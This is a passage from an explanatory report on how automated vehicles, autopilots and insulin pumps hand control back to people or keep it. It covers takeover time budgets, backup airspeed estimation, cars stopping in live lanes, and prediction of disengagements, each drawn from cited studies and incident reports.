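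Experiments give some support to a gradual handover, in which the driver and the automation share the steering for a while. The 2020 study of a two-phase haptic interface tested 26 people. A motor first guided the steering wheel, then assisted each driver according to how well they had recovered. Drivers regained control better with this interface than with an existing method.

Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter (2015) had 32 people drive in a simulator with several kinds of steering guidance, and switched it off without notice towards the end of each drive. Continuous guidance kept the car closer to the middle of the lane, but people steered less well for a short time after it stopped. Guidance that acted only when the car strayed more than half a metre from the middle had no such after-effect. People can get used to continuous help even while they are steering, so shared control doesn't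 fully protect them when that help suddenly stops.

Neither experiment tested a motor that was acting on a false sensor reading. If the system has misclassified a crack in the road as a lane line, a motor that fades out slowly keeps turning the wheel the wrong way for several seconds. A sudden release would be better in that case, provided the driver is already holding the wheel.

### Predictable is not the same as gradual

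A release can be abrupt but expected, or gradual but unexpected. For example, a car might abruptly stop steering at a motorway exit that the driver has known about for ten minutes. The Leeds experiment included releases at regular intervals but couldn't isolate the effect of predictability.

Casner and colleagues' tests of airline pilots provide cleaner evidence. The pilots coped better with emergencies that took the form they knew from training, even though these developed no more slowly than the unfamiliar ones. This suggests that knowing what is coming may matter more than a smooth transfer, but cars and aircraft differ too much to apply the result directly to drivers.

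Researchers could separate the effect of a gradual release from that of advance notice by testing drivers with sudden and fading releases, each with and without notice, while keeping the total time before the hazard the same. If a fade helped only when drivers had no notice, its main benefit would be the warning it gives, and a sound a few seconds before a sudden release might work as well.

### Who is steering?

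An advantage of an abrupt handover is that responsibility changes at one clear moment. In a gradual handover, the driver and the motor share the steering and can work against each other. Suppose a driver tries to swerve around an obstacle the car has not detected. The motor resists, so the driver pushes harder. If the motor then gives way suddenly, all that extra force goes into the steering, and the car may swerve much further than the driver intended.

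A driver may also believe the car is still doing its share of the driving when it isn't, as may have happened to the Tesla drivers who switched off Autosteer by accident. Two people sharing control can have the same problem, as the pilots of Air France 447 did when both moved their sticks.

Designers can limit the confusion by having the car announce a single moment when the driver becomes responsible, and fade its assistance only after that. United Nations Regulation No. 157 comes close to this by allowing a steering aid to fade out after the system switches off.

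### Can a warning come too early?

Liang and colleagues' review describes the link between time budgets and takeover results as an inverted U. The rise is well supported, but the fall at very long budgets combines several different results.

In some of the experiments that the review cites, giving drivers more time beyond a certain point didn't make takeovers safer, but it did no harm either. The review also counts slower, less efficient takeovers as a worse outcome, though these may delay traffic and are not necessarily more dangerous. The only real danger it describes is that very early takeover requests can seem like false alarms.

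Drivers sometimes prefer to have less time for a handover. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites one study in which people were most satisfied with seven seconds and paid more attention to their other task when they had nine. In another, people could have three, four, five or six seconds left when they took over, and most preferred four. All of them took over successfully, so the experiment can't show that six seconds was less safe than four.

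Other people want much more time, such as the older drivers who preferred 45 seconds to 15. The best length probably depends on the information in the request. Drivers could easily mistake an unexplained alarm for a false one if nothing happens for 45 seconds, but a message that the motorway exit is 45 seconds away gives them a reason to believe it. The inverted U therefore supports explaining early requests more than it supports delaying them.

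### Time budgets that adapt to the driver

Seven seconds may be plenty for one driver and too little for another, so a car could set a separate time budget for each takeover by adding a buffer to the predicted takeover time. Liang and colleagues tested how large that buffer should be.

In a driving simulator study at Delft University of Technology, 57 people each took over from the automation nine times. The simulated car drove at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway while the person did a memory task, pressing a button whenever a moving blue box returned to an earlier position. The task had three levels of difficulty, and traffic had three levels, from none to 20 vehicles per kilometre. At a random moment 30 to 60 seconds after the automation came on, three beeps and a message signalled the driver to take over. A collision blocked the road seven seconds ahead, or about 194 metres, and the driver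 had to change lanes to avoid it.

All the drivers avoided the collision. Heavier traffic led to harder braking, sharper steering and smaller margins, and drivers felt less safe. A harder memory task also reduced the minimum time-to-collision but did not significantly change how hard drivers braked or steered.

Drivers did best with a buffer of five or six seconds after their first deliberate input. They felt almost no risk, and they were more satisfied and braked more gently than with short buffers. Results were nearly identical at five and six seconds and did not worsen as the buffer grew, but the seven-second budget left no room to test buffers much longer than six seconds.

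There is a more serious problem with this result. Every request came seven seconds before the collision, so the buffer depended entirely on the driver:

**Buffer = 7 seconds − takeover time**

A driver with a buffer of five and a half seconds had taken over in one and a half. Such drivers may have done well because they were more alert or skilled, rather than because they had more time left. Part of the result also follows from arithmetic. If the car holds its speed until the driver acts, someone who first acts after four seconds is then three seconds from the collision, so the smallest time-to-collision can't be more than three seconds. To show that a longer buffer itself improves driving, researchers would have to randomly assign drivers different time budgets.

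Liang and colleagues also asked people after each takeover how much more or less time they would have liked. Most wanted more than seven seconds. Slower drivers asked for a longer total budget, but the buffer people wanted was fairly stable, at about 6.35 seconds for the fastest drivers and 5.30 for the rest. The proposed rule therefore adds 6.35 seconds to predicted takeover times of three seconds or less and 5.30 seconds to longer ones.

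| Predicted takeover time (s) | Buffer (s) | Time budget (s) | Distance at 100 km/h (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 6.35 | 7.85 | 218 |
| 3.0 | 6.35 | 9.35 | 260 |
| 3.1 | 5.30 | 8.40 | 233 |
| 5.0 | 5.30 | 10.30 | 286 |

The rule has an odd jump in the middle. A driver predicted to take over in 3.1 seconds gets almost a second less than one predicted to take over in 3.0. Liang and colleagues fitted a straight line to the same preferences, 0.86 times the takeover time plus 6.14 seconds, which avoids the jump and gives these drivers about 8.8 and 8.7 seconds.

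The budgets from the rule came closer than a fixed seven seconds to what drivers said they wanted, with an average error 13 per cent smaller. This is a weak test because most drivers had said that seven seconds was too short, so a fixed budget of eight or nine might have done just as well. The buffers also came from the same drivers' preferences, which makes a good match more likely. Nobody drove with an adaptive budget, and people may want something different once they have tried the extra time.

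A real car would also have to predict the takeover time before the driver responds. If it predicts three seconds but the driver has just dropped a phone and needs seven, the budget of 9.35 seconds leaves a buffer of only 2.35 seconds.

Adaptive budgets also require the car to predict the problem. Liang and colleagues intend their method mainly for situations that are not urgent, and say that a car should request a takeover or act immediately when another vehicle suddenly cuts in. Similarly, when a sensor suddenly fails, the car may calculate that its driver needs nine seconds, but it can't request the takeover that far in advance.

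The car can prepare for some of these situations by slowing down. If the sensors can detect a stationary obstacle 150 metres ahead and the driver needs 9.35 seconds, the car can travel at no more than 16 metres per second, or about 58 km/h. This works when fog or dirt reduces the sensors' range, because they still detect the obstacle in time. If the only sensor fails completely, driving slowly shortens the distance the car covers without guidance, but the driver gets the full 9.35 seconds only if another part of the car can keep steering for that long.

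## Can a system keep control instead of handing it back?

If another part of a vehicle can steer for nine seconds after a sensor fails, it may be able to steer for much longer, in which case no person has to step in. The automation can continue with a substitute for the lost measurement or at reduced performance, or it can stop the vehicle. Using a substitute requires the most from the remaining sensors, and a simple stop usually requires the least.

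### Estimating airspeed without the probes

Air France 447's autopilot disconnected because it needed at least two airspeed sources that agreed. Newer Airbus aircraft can calculate an airspeed without the Pitot probes. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* describes this "digital backup speed", which the computers calculate mainly from the aircraft's angle of attack, weight, flap position and load factor (lift as a multiple of weight).

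The method works because a wing's lift depends on its angle of attack and on the square of the airspeed. If the computers know the lift and the angle, only one speed fits:

**Airspeed is proportional to √(weight × load factor ÷ lift coefficient)**

The lift coefficient describes how much lift the wing produces at a given angle. In normal flight, it grows roughly in proportion to how far the wing is above its zero-lift angle, the angle at which it produces no lift. Suppose an aircraft flies at 270 knots with its wing 5 degrees above the zero-lift angle. If that difference rises to 6 degrees in level flight at the same weight, the speed must have fallen to 270 × √(5/6), or about 246 knots.

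A half-degree error in the angle would shift this estimate by 13 to 15 knots, and a 5 per cent error in the weight would shift it by about 7 knots. Airbus gives the accuracy as plus or minus 15 knots, and the display strikes through the last digit as a reminder that the figure is approximate. The estimate is coarse, but its error is much smaller than the 175-knot error from the blocked probe in the BEA's worked example. Airbus writes in *Airspeed information, whatever the conditions* (2025) that the engines can also provide airspeed, because debris affects them less than it affects a Pitot tube.

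Airbus introduced these functions on the A350 and offers updates for older models. They change what the autopilot does when air data fail:

| Airspeed sources left | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| One probe system | Autopilot disconnects | Stays on, but cannot land automatically |
| Backup speed only | Autopilot disconnects | Stays on, but follows only targets that the pilots dial in |
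| None | Autopilot disconnects | Holds level flight and heading, if flaps and landing gear are retracted |

If an updated A330 flew into ice crystals as Air France 447 did, its autopilot should stay engaged. The pilots would still have to deal with a fault, but they wouldn't have to fly by hand at the same time.

A backup airspeed doesn't guarantee that the autopilot will stay connected. The ATSB's *Erratic airspeed indications involving Boeing 787, VH-VKE, 450 km north of Darwin* describes a 2015 Jetstar flight on which ice affected all three probe systems at 40,000 feet and the autopilot disconnected within five seconds. The 787 also calculates an airspeed from the angle of attack, but a large difference between that figure and the probes' reading caused the disconnection.

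The airspeed reading was wrong for only about 17 seconds. But it twice dropped out for more than a tenth of a second, so the flight computers switched to a simpler mode, which had no autopilot and which the crew could not leave until they landed. The crew were four hours into an eight-hour flight, so they dumped fuel and flew by hand to Darwin. Boeing later increased how long the reading must be missing before the computers switch modes.

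Pilots also need to know which speed to believe. In a 2016 directive on the 787, since superseded, the FAA described a flight on which the displayed airspeed suddenly dropped while the autopilot was engaged. The pilot overrode the autopilot and pushed the nose down. Large inputs of this kind could have overloaded the aircraft's structure at its true speed. Comparing the two pilots' displays wouldn't have helped, because both normally show the same voted airspeed. The autopilot hadn't handed back control, but the pilot took over because of a false reading that would also have been on the display after a hand-back.

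### Doing less with less information

An autopilot that holds only height and heading is already working at reduced performance. With no airspeed data at all, the Airbus system sets the thrust to keep the aircraft near the middle of its safe speed range, far enough from both a stall and excessive speed that it doesn't need an exact airspeed.

According to Airbus, most reported autopilot losses follow a failure or restart of the flight management system, the computer that stores the route, rather than faulty air data. On A320-family aircraft built since 2021, the autopilot stays on when this happens. It no longer follows the stored route, but it keeps the aircraft stable while the pilots dial in the heading and altitude themselves.

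A car can also give up part of its performance. United Nations Regulation No. 157 already ties a car's maximum speed to how far its sensors can detect obstacles, and the same reasoning applies to following distance. If two cars travel at the same speed and can brake equally hard, the one behind avoids a collision when:

**Gap ≥ speed × delay before braking**

At 108 km/h, a car that starts braking one second after the car in front needs a gap of 30 metres. If dirt on the radar makes the system take another second to confirm each reading, the gap has to grow to 60 metres. If traffic leaves only 45 metres, that gap is enough only if both cars are travelling at 81 km/h or less. A car that has lost a side camera could similarly keep control by staying in its lane and not overtaking.

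Slowing down and leaving a larger gap have limits on a busy road. Other drivers tend to move into a large gap, and a car that slows to 60 km/h among traffic at 110 km/h becomes an obstacle. The driver also has to know why the car has slowed, or they may press the accelerator and cancel the extra margin.

### Bringing the vehicle to a stop

Stopping works well for trains. A train doesn't have to steer, and signals keep other trains out of the section of track it occupies, so railway engineers commonly design control systems to apply the brakes when they lose essential information. If a train catches fire in a tunnel, though, it is usually safer to continue to the next station than to stop.

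An aircraft in flight can't stop, because its wings produce lift only while it moves through the air. The nearest equivalent to stopping is landing, which needs more accurate information about height, speed and position than cruising does.

A car is between these two cases. Braking from 108 km/h at 4 metres per second squared takes 7.5 seconds and 113 metres. If the car had mapped the next 120 metres of its lane before its camera failed, it could stop within that distance, provided nothing had moved into its path. But no signal stops the traffic behind it. Stopping on the hard shoulder would be safer, but the car may have to cross other lanes to get there, which requires working side and rear sensors. A car with a severe sensor failure may therefore be able to stop only in its own lane, which is the most dangerous place to stop.

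Two fatal crashes in the United States show the danger of standing in a live lane. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that the news site Electrek matched both to crash reports Tesla had filed with NHTSA.

At about 9.25 pm on 6 October 2025, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida. According to Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway*, a lorry tried to avoid the car, clipped it and overturned. The impact pushed the Tesla into the side of a second lorry, and the Tesla's 43-year-old driver died. Just after 3 am on 31 October, another 2020 Model 3 had stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona, when a Ford pickup hit it from behind, and the Tesla's driver died.

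Tesla's reports list the driver assistance as "verified engaged" and the cars' speed as 0 mph. As in almost all its crash reports, Tesla blacked out the description and the software version, so the public can't tell whether the cars were using Autopilot or "Full Self-Driving", or why they stopped.

Electrek suspects phantom braking, in which a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, but acknowledges that a driver may have had a medical emergency while the system was in control. In that case, the system might have stopped the car as designed because the driver was unresponsive. No public evidence points specifically to a sensor conflict.

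The automation may not have made the cars stop. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* says the reports suggest that a system was engaged within 30 seconds of impact, the window for NHTSA's reporting rule. A car can brake from 65 mph to a standstill in about seven seconds. If "verified engaged" means engaged at any point in that window, a driver could have switched the system off and braked before the crash.

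Whatever the cause, the drivers behind had little time. By the rule of thumb applied earlier to the Ford crashes, a lorry driver travelling at 65 mph at night would notice from about 134 metres away that an unlit Model 3 was stationary. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, the lorry needs 84 metres to stop, so the driver has 1.7 seconds to start braking. Flashing hazard lights would increase that time. Stopping in a live lane spares the person in the car a takeover, but the drivers behind then have to react to an emergency without a takeover request.

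### Insulin pumps: a fixed dose for a limited time

Some systems can give a person much longer to respond. Automated insulin pumps for people with type 1 diabetes read a glucose sensor under the skin and adjust the background dose of insulin every few minutes. If the readings seem unreliable, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G pump gives a fixed "safe basal" dose for up to 1.5 hours. It returns to manual mode only if the wearer hasn't resolved the problem by then.

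The pump can also hand back control because its own dosing has stayed at a limit for too long. *Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart* reports that 338 of the 1,194 exits in the trial followed four hours at the maximum automatic dose or 2.5 hours at the minimum, plus the 1.5 hours of safe basal.

The newer MiniMed 780G has a longer limit. Medtronic's *Returning to SmartGuard feature* explains that automatic mode may stop after the pump has spent four hours setting the dose from its delivery history instead of from sensor readings. The home screen then shows the wearer what to do, such as entering a blood glucose measurement. *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control* describes another system, which starts a pre-programmed dose within 30 minutes of losing the sensor.

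A time limit is necessary because a fixed dose doesn't respond to meals or exercise. Suppose the dose is 0.2 units an hour too high, and each extra unit eventually lowers blood glucose by 50 mg/dL. Starting from 120, four hours of this would bring the wearer down to 80, which is still normal. Eight hours would bring it down to 40, which is dangerous. For any substitute whose error grows steadily, the limit is:

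**Safe duration = error the system can tolerate ÷ rate at which the error grows**

With a tolerance of two miles, the *Royal Majesty* could rely on dead reckoning for about four hours. A car steering blind along a straight motorway may have only about three seconds. The Airbus backup speed needs no time limit, because it should stay within 15 knots as long as its inputs are sound. The GPS receiver on the *Royal Majesty* had a workable substitute, but nothing limited how long the autopilot used it.

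The design can fail a person who is asleep or unwell, even when there are hours to spare. *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks* reports two cases of severe low blood glucose, each an hour after a lost wireless connection interrupted automatic control. Both people recovered. Exercise probably also contributed to one case, and an accidental insulin overdose to the other.

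Frequent exits burdened early users. In *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system*, children and adolescents with the 670G had 8.4 exits a week in the first two weeks and 4.2 in the third month. *Closed-loop systems*, a 2024 review, cites studies in which 33 per cent of adults had stopped using the 670G after 12 months and 30 per cent of children after six. Their main reasons included sensor error alerts, too many alarms, and the work of calibrating the sensor with finger-prick tests. Others kept the pump but used its automation less. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* found that time in automatic mode fell from 78 per cent at four weeks to 63 per cent at six months.

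Later pumps exited automated mode less often. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* recorded 1.2 exits per person a week, about a quarter of them overnight. Of those 1.2 exits, 0.5 occurred because safe basal ran out after the sensor expired or needed calibration. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* recorded 0.9 exits per person a week among 4,120 users, and the pump itself triggered fewer than half of them. The studies covered different groups of people, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the pumps.

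These results suggest a drawback to using frequent hand-backs to keep people in practice. The practice may well have helped the children whose exits halved, but people who find the interruptions tiresome can stop using the automation.

### Can a car predict that it will need help?

If a car could predict a disengagement several seconds ahead, it could slow down or alert the driver while the automation still worked. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) trained a camera-based driving model and recorded where its driving differed from that of human drivers. They then trained a second model to predict from the scene how badly the first would do.

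*Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2022) combined two models to predict disengagements, using real ones from BMW test cars. One model picked out difficult scenes, such as crowded intersections, in the camera images, and the other detected sudden changes in the car's motion. Averaging the two predicted disengagements seven seconds ahead with more than 85 per cent accuracy and a false-positive rate of 20 per cent. A follow-up, *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, used the car's planned path instead and drew on more than 2,600 disengagements.

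A false-positive rate of 20 per cent is far too high for a warning in ordinary driving. Suppose a driver has to take over once an hour and the model classifies each seven-second stretch separately. The hour contains 514 stretches, so the model would raise about 103 false alarms and at most one correct alarm.

The accuracy figure may also come from unusually eventful recordings. The Technical University of Munich's *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance* (2021) mentions about 2,500 interventions, while the paper describes 14 hours of driving. If both refer to the same data, there was an average of one intervention every 20 seconds, so the researchers probably kept only the stretches of driving around the interventions.

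Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Bridging Human Oversight and Black-box Driver Assistance*, tried to predict lane-keeping failures one to three seconds ahead. Their system combines dash-cam video, vehicle data and a map of the detected lane lines, and produces alerts with a reason in words, such as a sharp curve ahead. On 1,000 recorded samples, 78 per cent of its alerts were correct, but it caught only 47 per cent of the failures. Nearly half the samples were failures. Failures are much rarer on a normal drive, so a much smaller share of the alerts would be correct there.

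*BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) set a more realistic test with 162 hours of everyday driving by 150 people. Models could use road and cabin video, radar, vehicle signals and map data to predict a takeover within three seconds. At one false alarm an hour, the best model caught 28 per cent of takeovers, but its inputs included the driver's braking and steering. When the researchers removed those inputs and ended each recording at least a second before the driver acted, the models caught at most 2 per cent. Longer recordings of 30 to 60 seconds didn't help much.

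*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) estimated whether a driving model's plan would lead to a collision within three seconds.

| Work | Warning time | Share of events caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | 7 s | Over 85% accuracy overall | 20% of safe sequences |
| Wang and Zhou, lane keeping | 1 to 3 s | 47% | About 11% of normal samples |
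| Wang and colleagues, with driver inputs | Median 3 s | 28% | 1 an hour |
| Wang and colleagues, without them | Up to 3 s | At most 2% | 1 an hour |
| *Collision Risk Estimation* | Up to 3 s | 34 to 54% | 1 every 2 minutes |

All of these results come from recorded driving, some of it on public roads. The tests didn't measure how drivers in traffic respond to the warnings or how soon they begin to ignore them.

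The weak result in *BATON* may reflect the difficulty of predicting people more than sensors, since drivers initiated 92.5 per cent of the takeovers. Predicting when a driver will decide to brake is a different problem from predicting when a camera will lose the road. Wang and Zhou's study of everyday takeovers did find one early sign of disengagement, which was more likely when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than a model of human braking predicted for the distance left. How well sensor failures can be predicted probably depends on their cause. Thickening fog gives some warning, but a broken wire gives none, and then only a second source can keep the car under control.

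### Cost, wrong estimates and rarer hand-backs

The cost of keeping the automation in control depends on which sensors and computers the vehicle already has. Airbus provides its software updates free, and pilots need only self-study or some guided instruction. This is possible because the aircraft already had angle-of-attack sensors and the other instruments used to calculate the backup speed. Only about 70 per cent of A330s have computers that can take the update for flight management failures. A car with only cameras would need new hardware to get an independent measurement.

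A more serious objection is that the substitute may also be wrong. Backup speed doesn't depend on the Pitot probes, but it does depend on the angle-of-attack sensors. If those froze at about 4 degrees, as two did on the Perpignan flight, the calculated speed would hardly change in level flight while the aircraft slowed towards a stall. Working Pitot probes would reveal the discrepancy, but icing severe enough to also block them could leave the computers with two bad sources. An autopilot that disconnects at least alerts the crew to a problem. If it continues on a false estimate, it can use up the time the crew has to react, as the autothrottle did on Turkish Airlines 1951.

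Keeping control also makes hand-backs rarer, and people may handle the remaining ones worse. If an update prevents 95 out of 100 autopilot losses caused by bad air data, total risk rises only if crews become more than 20 times as likely to mishandle the other five. If one loss in 14 already ended badly, as in the BEA's comparison, an increase that large would be impossible because it would exceed 100%. But those flights are not a random sample, and the true share may be far lower.

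The failures that still force a hand-back may also come at worse moments. Without any airspeed data, the updated Airbus autopilot stays on only while the flaps and landing gear are retracted, so a crew who lost all air data on final approach would have to take over close to the ground.

Airbus has also made some of the remaining hand-backs less demanding. In alternate law, the computers on updated aircraft limit how far a pilot can raise the nose when the flaps and landing gear are retracted. This limit, which Air France 447 did not have, varies with altitude.
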